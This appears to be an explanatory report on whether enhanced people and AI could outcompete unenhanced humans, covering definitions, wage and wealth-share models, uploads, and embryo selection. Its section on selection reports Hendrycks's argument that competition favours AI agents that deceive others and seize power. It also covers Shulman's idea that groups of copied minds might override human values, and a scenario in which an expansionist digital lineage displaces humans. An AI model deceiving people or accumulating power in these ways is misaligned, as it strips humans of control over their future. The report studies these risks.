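# Human control in a world where enhanced people and AI outcompete the unenhanced

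## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Human enhancement is the use of technology, such as gene editing, drugs or brain implants, to raise people's physical or mental capacities beyond what is normal. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need human thought. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have asked whether the two together could leave unenhanced people with little power in the economy and politics, and whether anyone who could be called human would then still be in control.

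Suppose a sixty-year-old woman in some future decade owns her house outright. She has no implant and her parents did nothing to her genes. The couple next door edited the embryos of both their children, who learn faster than any child did in her day. Her nephew uses a brain implant to direct several hundred AI systems that do what an accounting firm used to do. AI does most of the other work in town too, including the council staff's. The woman lives comfortably on a pension and some shares. She votes at every election, but the candidates are all enhanced, AI systems draft their programmes, and she cannot follow the main arguments about the budget. People like her own a smaller share of everything each year and decide very little, although nobody has broken a law or taken anything from her.

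No such town exists, though companies already sell early versions of some of its parts. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) gives prices for embryo screening, which estimates likely traits from thousands of small genetic variants. Orchid Health charges $2,500 per embryo, on top of about $15,000 for a cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Nucleus Genomics sells screening and IVF together for about $40,000, and its sample report predicts a child's height, eye colour and an IQ two points higher. In December 2025 two committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine judged this kind of screening unproven and advised clinics not to use it yet. Embryo editing is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 researchers at Columbia University reported changing genes in early human embryos with far less damage to the chromosomes than older methods caused, but Dieter Egli, who led the work, does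 not think the technique is ready for reproductive use. Brain implants also exist, mostly for medical use. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes interfaces that let paralysed people control a wheelchair, a tablet or a robotic arm by thought.

### Why enhancement and AI belong together

In practice, the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people and the gap between people and machines contribute to each other, although each could be studied separately.

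AI speeds up the biology that enhancement needs. Gene editing depends on enzymes that find a chosen stretch of DNA and cut or rewrite it, and biologists used to get better ones largely by trial and error. InternetUA's *ШІ навчився точніше редагувати ДНК* (2026) describes a team in Shanghai that started with Fanzor, a small fungal protein that barely worked in human cells, and used a computer model to choose promising mutations without laboratory data. Five of those mutations together raised the efficiency of editing a human gene from 3% to 36%. After further changes, the tool edited nearly half the cells in a test on human blood stem cells, compared with barely 1% for the natural protein, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time in mouse embryos. The same month, 张 (2026) reported in *总编辑圈点丨AI设计出合成RNA引导核酸酶，不仅能模仿自然，更能超越自然* that scientists at Berkeley had used AI to design editing enzymes,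 some of which outperformed the natural ones. An earlier AI-designed editor, OpenCRISPR-1, differs from the standard natural enzyme by 403 mutations and makes about 95% fewer edits at known wrong sites, according to the review *Strategies and mechanisms of precision genome engineering*. *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments* presents an AI agent that also plans experiments. It picks the editing system, designs the experiment and analyses the data. The agent's makers used it to knock out four genes in human lung cancer cells.

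Even with better editing tools, scientists still need to know which genes to change. Editing an embryo for a complex trait would mean altering dozens to thousands of scattered sequences (Mother Jones, 2026), and scientists understand most of the genome poorly. So far AI has improved the tools more than it has improved that understanding.

Competition with AI gives people a reason to pursue enhancement. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician whom Mother Jones interviewed, spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute working on how to stop AI from destroying humanity. He concluded that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to find the answer. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advocate editing embryos, hoping that some of the resulting children would do better. The founders of Bootstrap Bio, a startup interested in modifying intelligence, made a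 similar argument before the company ran out of money. Elon Musk argues instead, in Erler and Müller's summary, that AI will make people obsolete unless they merge with it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humanity could fade into a side branch of evolution or "figure out what a successful merge looks like".

These two reasons call for very different amounts of enhancement. A few hundred brilliant researchers might be enough to make AI safe, but to avoid obsolescence nearly everyone would have to enhance, and do so again each time AI improved. Mother Jones lists Altman, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Brian Armstrong among investors in genetic optimisation who also have a great deal of money in AI.

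Another reason to consider AI and human enhancement together is that, when both are under way, whether humans are still in control depends partly on whom the word "human" covers. If AI alone took the leading place, humans as a whole would have lost it, whereas if enhanced people alone took it, those in the lead would at least be the children of humans. With both under way, the leading place could go to AI, enhanced people, or some combination in which nobody can say where the person stops and the machine begins.

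### Where enhancement begins

People disagree about what counts as enhancement, and the definition determines who counts as enhanced. In *Enhancement*, Danaher sets out two definitions. The functionalist definition covers any change that moves a person beyond the human norm for an attribute, such as raising an IQ from around 100 to over 170. The welfarist definition covers any change to body or mind that leaves a person better off than before. Under the welfarist definition, an antidepressant enhances a depressed patient, which most people would rather call treatment. The functionalist definition is also hard to apply, because people vary so much that the norm is difficult to identify. Danaher still prefers it because some changes, such as living past 120 in good health, are so far outside the normal range that "enhancement" is the only word that fits.

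Erler and Müller also define enhancement by reference to normal functioning, but they allow for a mixed category. A COVID-19 vaccine, for example, is medicine because it protects health and an enhancement because it confers an immunity that people do not normally have. They distinguish enhancements from tools such as calculators, which multiply for you without improving your arithmetic. Danaher uses the term more broadly and counts cars and books as "external" enhancements.

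The functionalist definition of enhancement is the most useful for a question about competition, because competition depends on what one group can do and another cannot. This report therefore calls people enhanced if genetic, pharmaceutical, surgical or electronic means have raised their capacities beyond the present human range, and calls all other people unenhanced. The range has to stay fixed at the present one, because otherwise each generation of enhanced people would shift it and nobody would ever count as enhanced. By this definition, a vaccinated person is unenhanced, and so is a child who a screening company says has two extra IQ points.

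Using ordinary tools does not count as enhancement either, however good the tools are. A woman with an excellent AI assistant on her phone is unenhanced, though she may get more done than a man with a modest implant. She is back where she started when the phone is off, which suggests that her own functioning has not changed, but the same may be true of him when the implant is off. The boundary between a tool and an implant is partly a convention, and it will matter again for proposals to keep people in charge by joining them to AI.

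Some changes might be so great that even "enhanced person" would be the wrong term. A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or modelled on them, with capacities so far beyond ours that people dispute whether to call it human. An upload is a mind run on a computer by copying the structure of a particular human brain; the economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em". *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the hypothetical procedure. Someone would scan a brain in enough detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, combine that network with computer models of the different types of neuron, and run the result on a powerful computer. Even enthusiasts disagree about whether the original person would survive the transfer.

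A successor is any kind of agent that takes over the leading place from unenhanced people, whether or not it descends from them. Enhanced people, uploads and AI systems could all be successors.

### Displacement, control and disempowerment

Displacement occurs when unenhanced people stop being the kind of agent that holds most resources and makes most decisions. In principle, one could measure it by adding up who owns what and who decides what. The term leaves open whether anyone is worse off.

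Control is the ability to set goals for society, have them carried out, and revise them later. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) has a similar definition, in which being in control means setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. On this account, whoever is in control must notice what is going on, decide what to do about it and act. They also need enough capacity to overcome obstacles, and subordinates who work toward roughly the same goals. Humanity as a whole has no central authority, so its goals emerge from what billions of people and institutions do, but it can still exercise control in this sense. The paper gives the example of the ozone layer. Scientists saw it thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the bans worked.

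Chin and colleagues add that control always belongs to somebody in particular, at a particular level. The woman in the town controls her household but has little control over the budget, while her enhanced neighbours may have kept theirs. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without AI gaining it, because AI disrupts the things people relied on to reach their goals. A handover, by contrast, is a deliberate transfer of control over humanity's future to AI, and nobody in the town voted for one. A gradual loss of control without a handover might be hard to stop where many powers compete, which is why writers on the subject sometimes bring in the idea of a singleton. The term comes from Bostrom, who in *The Future of Human Evolution* uses it for a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. That power could be a world government or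 take another form.

Disempowerment is a lasting loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two degrees. Relative disempowerment means people lose their share of influence but stay well off, perhaps better off than ever. Absolute disempowerment means they lose so much influence that their basic needs and freedoms are no longer secure, for instance because AI systems have outbid them for land and energy. The woman in the town is at most relatively disempowered. For humanity as a whole to count as disempowered, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also require that the lost influence cannot realistically be restored, so merely delegating work to machines would not qualify.

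### Where the question came from

The biological side of the question grew out of a debate about improving the species. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley used "transhumanism" for the idea that humanity could transcend itself by realising new possibilities of its own nature. By the early 2000s transhumanists, who wanted safe enhancement to be available to everyone, were arguing with bioconservatives, who opposed using technology to expand human capacities or alter human biology. Bostrom recounts that some bioconservatives, the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, wanted to make inheritable genetic modification a crime against humanity because they expected posthumans and ordinary people to end up enslaving or killing one another.

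In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) made a single evolutionary argument about both uploads and machine intelligences. One danger he listed is that competition among such minds slowly erodes humanity's core values. He also noted that a type of agent can be outcompeted in two senses, by holding a shrinking share of all resources or by holding less and less until it dies out. The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment is similar.

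Kulveit and colleagues moved the argument from the far future to existing institutions. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because these institutions need human labour and cooperation, and may stop serving people well once AI is more competitive in nearly every role. People could lose control this way without a sudden machine takeover. Enhanced people complicate this argument, since a state that no longer needed ordinary workers might still need enhanced ones.

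The AI part of this scenario is no longer remote. In 2026 AI systems design working gene editors and plan the experiments that use them, and Chin and colleagues report that Amazon made its own coding agent mandatory for most of its engineers. They also cite controlled debates in which GPT-4, released in 2023, was more persuasive than human opponents when it had a few demographic details about the person it was debating.

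### Three separate disputes

Whether displacement would happen depends on how strong the competitive pressure is, how far and how fast enhancement can go, and whether laws and property would hold displacement back.

Would this count as disempowerment, and if so, whose? Someone could expect unenhanced people to lose nearly all their influence but deny that humanity would lose any, because enhanced people are human too. Someone else could agree but object that this doesn't help the woman in the town.

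Agreement about the facts will not settle whether the town would be bad. A transhumanist and a bioconservative could both expect it to come about exactly as described and still disagree about whether anyone should try to prevent it.

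## How competition moves income and resources away from unenhanced people

If unenhanced people own a smaller share of everything each year and nobody has robbed them, the cause must be ordinary competition, in which those who work for less, save more or multiply faster end up with more. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked how far such a process could go. He argued against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has already led from mindless organisms to language and science. He replies that past progress may have been luck, and that the conditions behind it may not last. He thinks nobody has good grounds for confidence in a good outcome, though he does not predict a bad one.

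### Two ways to lose to more efficient minds

Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploads who make many copies of themselves. Neuroscientists then learn to separate a mind's faculties and connect them with faculties from other uploads. Faculties built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, and a market in them develops. An upload rents an arithmetic module, later a language module, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and makes its decisions for it. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and are outcompeted. The process could end in a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom's concern is that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth, not that the minds would be made of silicon.

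Bostrom also sees how this scenario might fail. An arithmetic faculty may work well only with the language faculty it developed alongside, in which case whole minds of roughly human size would stay competitive. Firms similarly keep some work in-house because contracting it out costs too much. But Bostrom sees no reason to count on whole minds staying competitive, since human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

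In the second scenario the workers stay conscious but no longer enjoy themselves. Humour, love, games and dancing were part of a way of life that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but in a future economy the most competitive way of life might be non-stop drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some output measure. Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a display of fitness, like the peacock's tail, which only a fit bird can grow. Many natural displays exist to attract mates, which uploads do not need, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would learn more from that than from any display, just as lenders already trust bank statements over Rolex watches. He adds that some displays have no value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, at which chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

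Both scenarios assume that human preferences are currently in evolutionary disequilibrium. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm at every opportunity, but hardly any man does. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Our preferences formed under older conditions, and if present conditions lasted long enough, selection would favour people who badly want children or who dislike birth control. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a religious group opposed to birth control, whose women have nine children on average. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, so the comfort of the past two centuries has depended on people reproducing slowly and having little desire to reproduce faster.

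Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* supports the same argument with a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands no longer had to infect anything or build a protein coat, and the ones that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations, the genome had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. The experiment shows how quickly selection can remove whatever is no longer useful. But only copying mattered in the dish, while an economy also has customers, and as long as some of them are people, it pays to supply what people like.

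Bostrom thinks the result would be a disaster even if the losers survived and only their share shrank, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that others would have put to better purposes. The losers are what he calls eudaemonic agents, who stay conscious and keep interests outside work. Enhanced people and uploads can be eudaemonic agents too. On his argument, unenhanced people are among the first to fall behind, and enhanced people who keep interests outside work may be next.

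### How a group can grow richer and lose its share

Losing a share requires nothing more than growing more slowly than somebody else. Suppose unenhanced people start with wealth U, and that enhanced people, uploads and any AI systems that own property start with wealth E. The first fortune grows at a constant rate g and the second at a constant rate h. After t years the share held by unenhanced people is

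share = 1 / (1 + (E/U) × exp((h − g) × t))

where exp is the exponential function. The growth rates matter only through the gap between them. A poor economy and a booming one give the same result if the gap is the same.

In one example, unenhanced people begin with 90% of all wealth, and their wealth grows at 5% a year while the other group's grows at 15%, both compounded continuously. The ratio of the other group's wealth to theirs, E/U, starts at one ninth. Because the growth rates differ by 0.10, the ratio is multiplied by exp(0.10 × t) after t years. The two groups have equal wealth when this factor reaches 9, after about 22 years. Unenhanced people's share falls to 10% when it reaches 81, after about 44 years.

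| Years | Unenhanced wealth | Other wealth | Unenhanced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 148 | 45 | 77% |
| 22 | 270 | 270 | 50% |
| 44 | 810 | 7,290 | 10% |
| 68 | 2,690 | 266,000 | 1% |

Unenhanced people get richer every year in this example, and after 44 years they have nine times as much wealth as at the start. They should easily be able to afford anything that factories can make in larger numbers. But total wealth has grown 81-fold over the same period, and if the price of land has kept up with it, their wealth buys only a ninth as much land as it did at the start. For anything in fixed supply, a purely relative loss of wealth becomes an absolute loss in what they can buy.

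The example is only an illustration, and a gap of ten percentage points lasting 44 years is very large. With a gap of one point, the groups would take about 220 years to draw level. The size of the gap depends on what each group earns and saves. If unenhanced people could buy the same shares as everyone else and held on to them, much of the gap would close, though whether owners keep what they own is a separate dispute.

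The formula also treats the groups as closed, but a family can include both enhanced and unenhanced people. When unenhanced parents leave everything to their edited children, wealth passes from unenhanced to enhanced people without leaving the family. If nearly all parents had edited children and left them everything, unenhanced people would lose most of their wealth within a generation or two through inheritance alone, though few people would consider this a defeat.

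### Why a machine's cost limits a person's wage

Most people own little and live mainly on wages. Once a machine can do a job, an employer has no reason to pay a person much more than the machine costs. Suppose a firm can rent software that does a bookkeeper's work for $3,000 a year. A bookkeeper who asks for $40,000 may keep the job for a while because of a contract or because some clients prefer to deal with a person, but eventually a competitor will use the software and charge less. If the price of the software drops to $300, the most a bookkeeper can ask drops too, regardless of how much the bookkeeper needs for food and housing.

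*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that for most of history, before industrialisation, land was scarce but the number of workers could grow. Each extra worker on the same land added less to the harvest, and the population grew until an extra worker produced just enough to live on. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus. Industrialisation made labour the scarce factor, and wages rose along with a twentyfold increase in output. If machines can do human work and factories can build more of them at will, labour becomes plentiful again.

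This time people would have less protection than in the old Malthusian economy. Back then, when wages fell below subsistence, workers died or had fewer children, and the resulting shortage of labour pushed wages back up. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that this floor disappears once machines can replace workers, because wages can then fall to the cost of keeping a machine running. Machines also tend to get cheaper to build and run, while a child needs about as much food and space as ever. Even without starvation, the unenhanced population could shrink if many people decided against having children because housing was too expensive.

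The ceiling on wages could still be a high one, since a machine's price depends on what else the machine could be doing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages settle once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do. In his model the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

work done = human labour + computing power / α

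where α is the computing power a machine needs to do one unit of that work. Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy, logistics and science as examples. Other work, perhaps crafts or hospitality, he calls supplementary. As computing power becomes abundant, machines end up doing at least part of all bottleneck work. From then on, an hour of a person's labour is worth exactly as much as the computing power it saves. If a unit of computing power produces output A, the wage is A × α, with α taken from the most computation-heavy task that the person can do. Supplementary workers earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise employers would replace them.

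In the long run both A and α are constant in this model, so wages settle at a positive level while output keeps growing with computing power, and labour's share of income falls to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in 2023, equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. Computing power may eventually reach a maximum of 10^54 operations a second. Even at the higher estimate for the brain, ten billion people would then supply about one part in 10^26 of the total.

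Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group earn more in total than before AGI. If a small group of them moved to a zone without AGI, working as they used to, they would produce as much as they did before. If the wider economy is efficient, they must already earn at least that much outside the zone, since otherwise moving them there would raise total output. The argument applies only to total wages, so particular workers can still lose badly. When computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting only for software, each breakthrough takes effect at once, and a skill's wage drops suddenly when the last task that needed it is automated. When the software exists but computing power is short, the change is gradual and total wages rise throughout.

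The zone argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce things. Epoch AI adds land. Let output be

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

where A is now the level of technology, L is all labour, human and machine, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. If labour and capital both grow k-fold while land and technology stand still, the wage changes by a factor of k^(−c). With c at 0.1, a thousandfold increase in machines and factories cuts the wage in half, and technology has to double over the same period to prevent that. Epoch AI expects innovation to win this race for years, perhaps well after AGI is in wide use, and then to lose it. Even 1% growth in productivity a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Epoch AI's rough odds are one in three that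 wages fall below subsistence before 2045 and two in three that they do so within a century.

Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if some other resource is scarce, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for it. He expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage. Both accounts could be right about different periods, Restrepo's while the supply of energy and usable land keeps growing and Epoch AI's once they run short. Neither account relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything. The weaker party's gain may still leave it with a wage too low to live on.

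Other growth models disagree about how long scarce human work would keep wages up. In Korinek and Suh (2024), wages depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and they may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) accounts for where machines get their training data. When the economy badly needs tasks that only people can perform, people do more of them, which generates the data that AI lacked, and AI gets better at them. In this model, wages stagnate when tasks are strong complements and grow without limit when one task can replace another easily enough. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), the set of tasks that require a person shrinks towards nothing, and what happens to labour income depends largely on whether technology raises the productivity of the remaining human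 work fast enough to compensate.

For now, the outlook is better than this suggests. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. In their model, wages peak at a certain labour share, and automation raises wages as long as the actual share is above that level. They estimate that the share is above that level in the United States and the eleven other industrialised countries they examined, and that the fall in labour's share produced 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Below that level, further automation lowers wages, and full automation would take an economy far below it.

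Workers can be displaced without their wages falling. In Restrepo's model, the average worker earns more than before AGI, while the owners of computing power collect nearly all income. An enhanced worker with twice the capacity of an unenhanced one saves twice as much computing power and earns twice the wage, but that wage also stops growing while the economy keeps growing. On these assumptions, an enhanced worker without capital is displaced only a little later than an unenhanced one, and the more lasting division is between people who own machines and people who don't.

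### What changes when workers can be copied

A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult with all the original's skills. Bostrom identifies two limits on human population growth, the slowness of reproduction and people's limited desire for it. Copying would remove both, since a few uploads who liked making copies would soon outnumber the rest. He suggests that the population might double in days. If it doubled every week, one upload would become more than eight billion after 33 weeks, given enough computers to run them.

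The hard part of copying an upload is supplying a computer to run the copy, and Bostrom expects income to fall until uploads can no longer afford to copy themselves often. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and allowed unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt. Settling other planets would not help for long, because an exponentially growing population would outgrow the new resources. Even a civilisation that expanded in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only roughly in proportion to the square of the time elapsed.

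Hanson describes such an economy in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that uploads arrive before anyone builds comparably capable AI by other means. Employers copy the most productive people, so most uploads descend from fewer than a thousand originals. Competition among the copies drives their wages down to about the cost of the hardware they run on. At these wages, biological humans can no longer compete for work, so they live on what they own. The low wages are also part of the reason the economy doubles every month or so. The typical upload is poor and works most of the time, even though the upload economy as a whole is enormously rich.

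Copying may also change how well workers cooperate. Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that selection would favour groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Human organisations spend a great deal on contracts, supervision and incentives because their members want different things. A group of copies with the same goals could avoid much of that expense, and its members might accept deletion if the work required it. Shulman thought such groups could make uploads more likely to override human values, though they might also help solve problems that need worldwide coordination. Unenhanced people may therefore have to compete with disciplined organisations as well as cheap individual workers.

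Brain emulation is nowhere near producing uploads in Bostrom's or Hanson's sense. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work on it directly. The report reserves "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, which uploading would require, whereas a simulation only has to match the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent a memory, while an emulation would either find the memory or indicate that there is none.

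Brain mapping has advanced fastest. The cost of tracing one neuron and its connections fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first complete map, of a tiny worm, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even at $100 each a map would cost more than $8 trillion, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Recording brain activity is further behind. No method can yet capture every impulse from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and without such recordings researchers often cannot tell how strongly the neurons on a map affect each other. No one knows how much further detail, such as hormones or the cells that surround neurons, a faithful copy would need.

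Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the best-known result since then. In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a software model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. The model has no rules for changing its connections, so the fly cannot form memories, and employers would have little use for a copied worker who could not remember instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* covers a later map of a male fly with more than 166,000 neurons. Work on copying human brains is still mostly at the planning stage. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a Stanford group wants to train a model of the human brain on five years' worth of new data, and that questions remain about whether this is feasible or useful.

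Hanson and Shulman's economic argument about copied people also applies to AI systems, to the extent that those systems can do people's work. AI systems are already software, and anyone with a trained model can run as many copies of it as their computers allow. The main difference is who takes over. Some people would regard Hanson's uploads as human successors because they remember a human childhood, but it is harder to regard a language model that way.

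### How far selection would go

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how well the variants reproduce. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets these conditions. Developers try many designs, base new systems on the ones that did well and drop the others. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armed forces to favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power, because organisations that hold back will fall behind.

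The result of selection depends on who does the selecting, though. Dog breeders selected strongly for thousands of years and produced animals that are mostly friendly to people. Buyers who want honest and obedient AI could push development in the same direction. But they can select only for what they notice, and an army or a trading firm may have a use for an agent that deceives outsiders. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where the buyer's interests conflict with everyone else's, or where the buyer cannot check what the system is doing.

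Inheritance also works differently in software, Bostrom points out, because uploads could check every copy against the original before running it and so prevent random mutations. New types would still appear as minds learned, changed themselves or combined their faculties in untried ways. He adds that evolution would not need mutations, because some people alive today would gladly make as many copies of themselves as they could. A society could prevent new types from arising by banning all experimentation and enhancement, but he thinks such a static world undesirable in itself.

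*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that a single expansionist lineage might be enough to move resources away from unenhanced people, even if nearly every hopeful assumption holds. In its scenario, AI is fairly friendly at first, defences hold, and the other powers treat the Earth as a protected zone with something like property rights. But if even one line of digital minds sets out to acquire all the resources it can, its descendants will inherit the trait and end up owning the most. The essay guesses, with great uncertainty, that most biological humans die or die out within 10 to 80 years. A coalition of AI systems and uploads could agree to stop the process, but its members might experience centuries in one calendar year and no longer care by the end of it. The guess assumes that no authority is strong enough to restrain such a lineage. Hanson has objected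 that an authority with that much power would itself be dangerous, since it could also suppress worthwhile change.

Bostrom gives a reason to expect less efficient agents to fare better, even in a world at war over resources. Intelligent agents, unlike plants competing for light, can negotiate. Each side would probably recruit whoever was useful, whether efficient or not, and advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their motives and fix them in place. Less efficient agents who had joined the winning alliance would then be safe for good. Bostrom considers this route wasteful and risky and would rather have a singleton from the start. Unenhanced people may also have little to offer by the time the bargaining starts, and their brains might be the hardest kind to scan, so others could never be sure of their loyalty. An early alliance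 looks much more promising for them than a late one.

All these arguments treat society as a market or an ecosystem, an approach Jedlička (2026) objects to in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He finds that every feedback loop in two accounts of gradual decline, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, makes matters worse. In his view, both leave out the loops that could slow the decline, in which people notice what is happening to them, disagree about its meaning, organise and fight back. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than English textile workers were in 1811. The Writers Guild of America had already demanded rules on AI use during its 2023 strike. Jedlička expects others to organise in AI's defence because their jobs and businesses will depend on it, and he thinks serious conflict between the two camps is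 more likely than a smooth decline.

His historical cases only modestly support the hope that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking, by the Luddites and in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolt, an option governments did not have in 1811. Unenhanced people could also end up worse off if they resisted and lost. Still, the criticism is a reason to doubt any precise timetable, including the 44 years in the example above, because politics is likely to interrupt a growth gap that lasts for decades.

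Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, so a single worldwide slide seems unlikely to him. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and regulating markets, the Chinese state keeps tight control of its economy, and the United States relies mostly on voluntary rules. Bostrom would reply that a country that restrains its most efficient agents falls behind countries that do not. How quickly it falls behind depends on the difference in growth rates. A bloc that began with half the world's wealth and grew one percentage point more slowly than the rest would still have about 27% after a century. If it grew ten percentage points more slowly, its share would fall to about 27% after ten years and below 1% after fifty.

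## Whether biological enhancement could keep pace with AI

If people fall behind AI, they might try to catch up by becoming more capable. Brain implants aside, there are four biological ways to try: drugs and electrical stimulation, choosing among embryos, editing embryos, and gene therapy in adults. Pharmacies and clinics already supply the first two methods.

### Drugs and embryo selection

Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate change the levels of the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Electrical stimulation through the scalp makes parts of the brain slightly more or less excitable. Researchers have found mostly small, temporary gains in healthy adults. A tired accountant may work better on modafinil, but other accountants manage the same work without it, so the drug hardly takes her beyond the present human range. She can start today and switch when something better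 becomes available, but Sparrow (2015) points out in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* that she may be unable to switch if the old drug causes dependence.

Embryo selection doesn't change an embryo's genes. A screening company combines the effects of each embryo's many genetic variants into a polygenic score, and the parents pick which embryo to implant. Nucleus Genomics compares more than seven million positions in the DNA of up to 20 embryos for about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF, according to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026).

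The expected gain from picking the embryo with the top score is

gain = m × r × s

where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), r is the predictor's accuracy, and s is the spread between siblings in IQ points. With more embryos m rises, but slowly. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

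Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) estimates the gain from selecting embryos with an ideal predictor, meaning one with an accuracy of 1. It assumes that the inherited differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. For ten embryos, the formula gives 1.54 × 1 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points over a randomly chosen embryo. According to the blog Interweave Consulting (2016), the table from the paper's simulation of ten million couples has the same figure. The blog compares 11.5 points to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

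Real predictors are less accurate. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* introduced a score that explains 16.4% of the variation in a reasoning test. But a score's usefulness for choosing between embryos depends on how well it distinguishes siblings. The later paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), gives a within-family accuracy of about 0.45, corrected for the imprecision of short ability tests. The makers have kept their scoring method secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild the score.

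The accuracy of 0.45 is measured against ability itself, which also depends on upbringing and chance, so s must differ from Shulman and Bostrom's value. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the general population and about 1/√2 of that among siblings, which makes s about 10.6 points. On this scale, even an ideal predictor has an accuracy of only 0.71. For ten embryos, the gain is 1.54 × 0.45 × 10.6, or about 7.3 points.

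Other research is less favourable. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that scores explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42. But *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* attributes about half of the predictive power to differences between families, which don't help in choosing between siblings. If the correlation halves to 0.21, the gain from ten embryos is about 3.4 points.

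| Embryos | Ideal predictor | Accuracy 0.45 | Accuracy 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 12.0 | 5.6 |

Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus advertises a bigger number, 14.3 points among ten embryos. This is the difference between the embryos with the lowest and highest estimated IQs. The highest is about 7 points above the average, and Komando mentions an outside analysis that puts the advantage closer to 5. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to change advertisements suggesting that it could accurately pick the embryo with the highest IQ.

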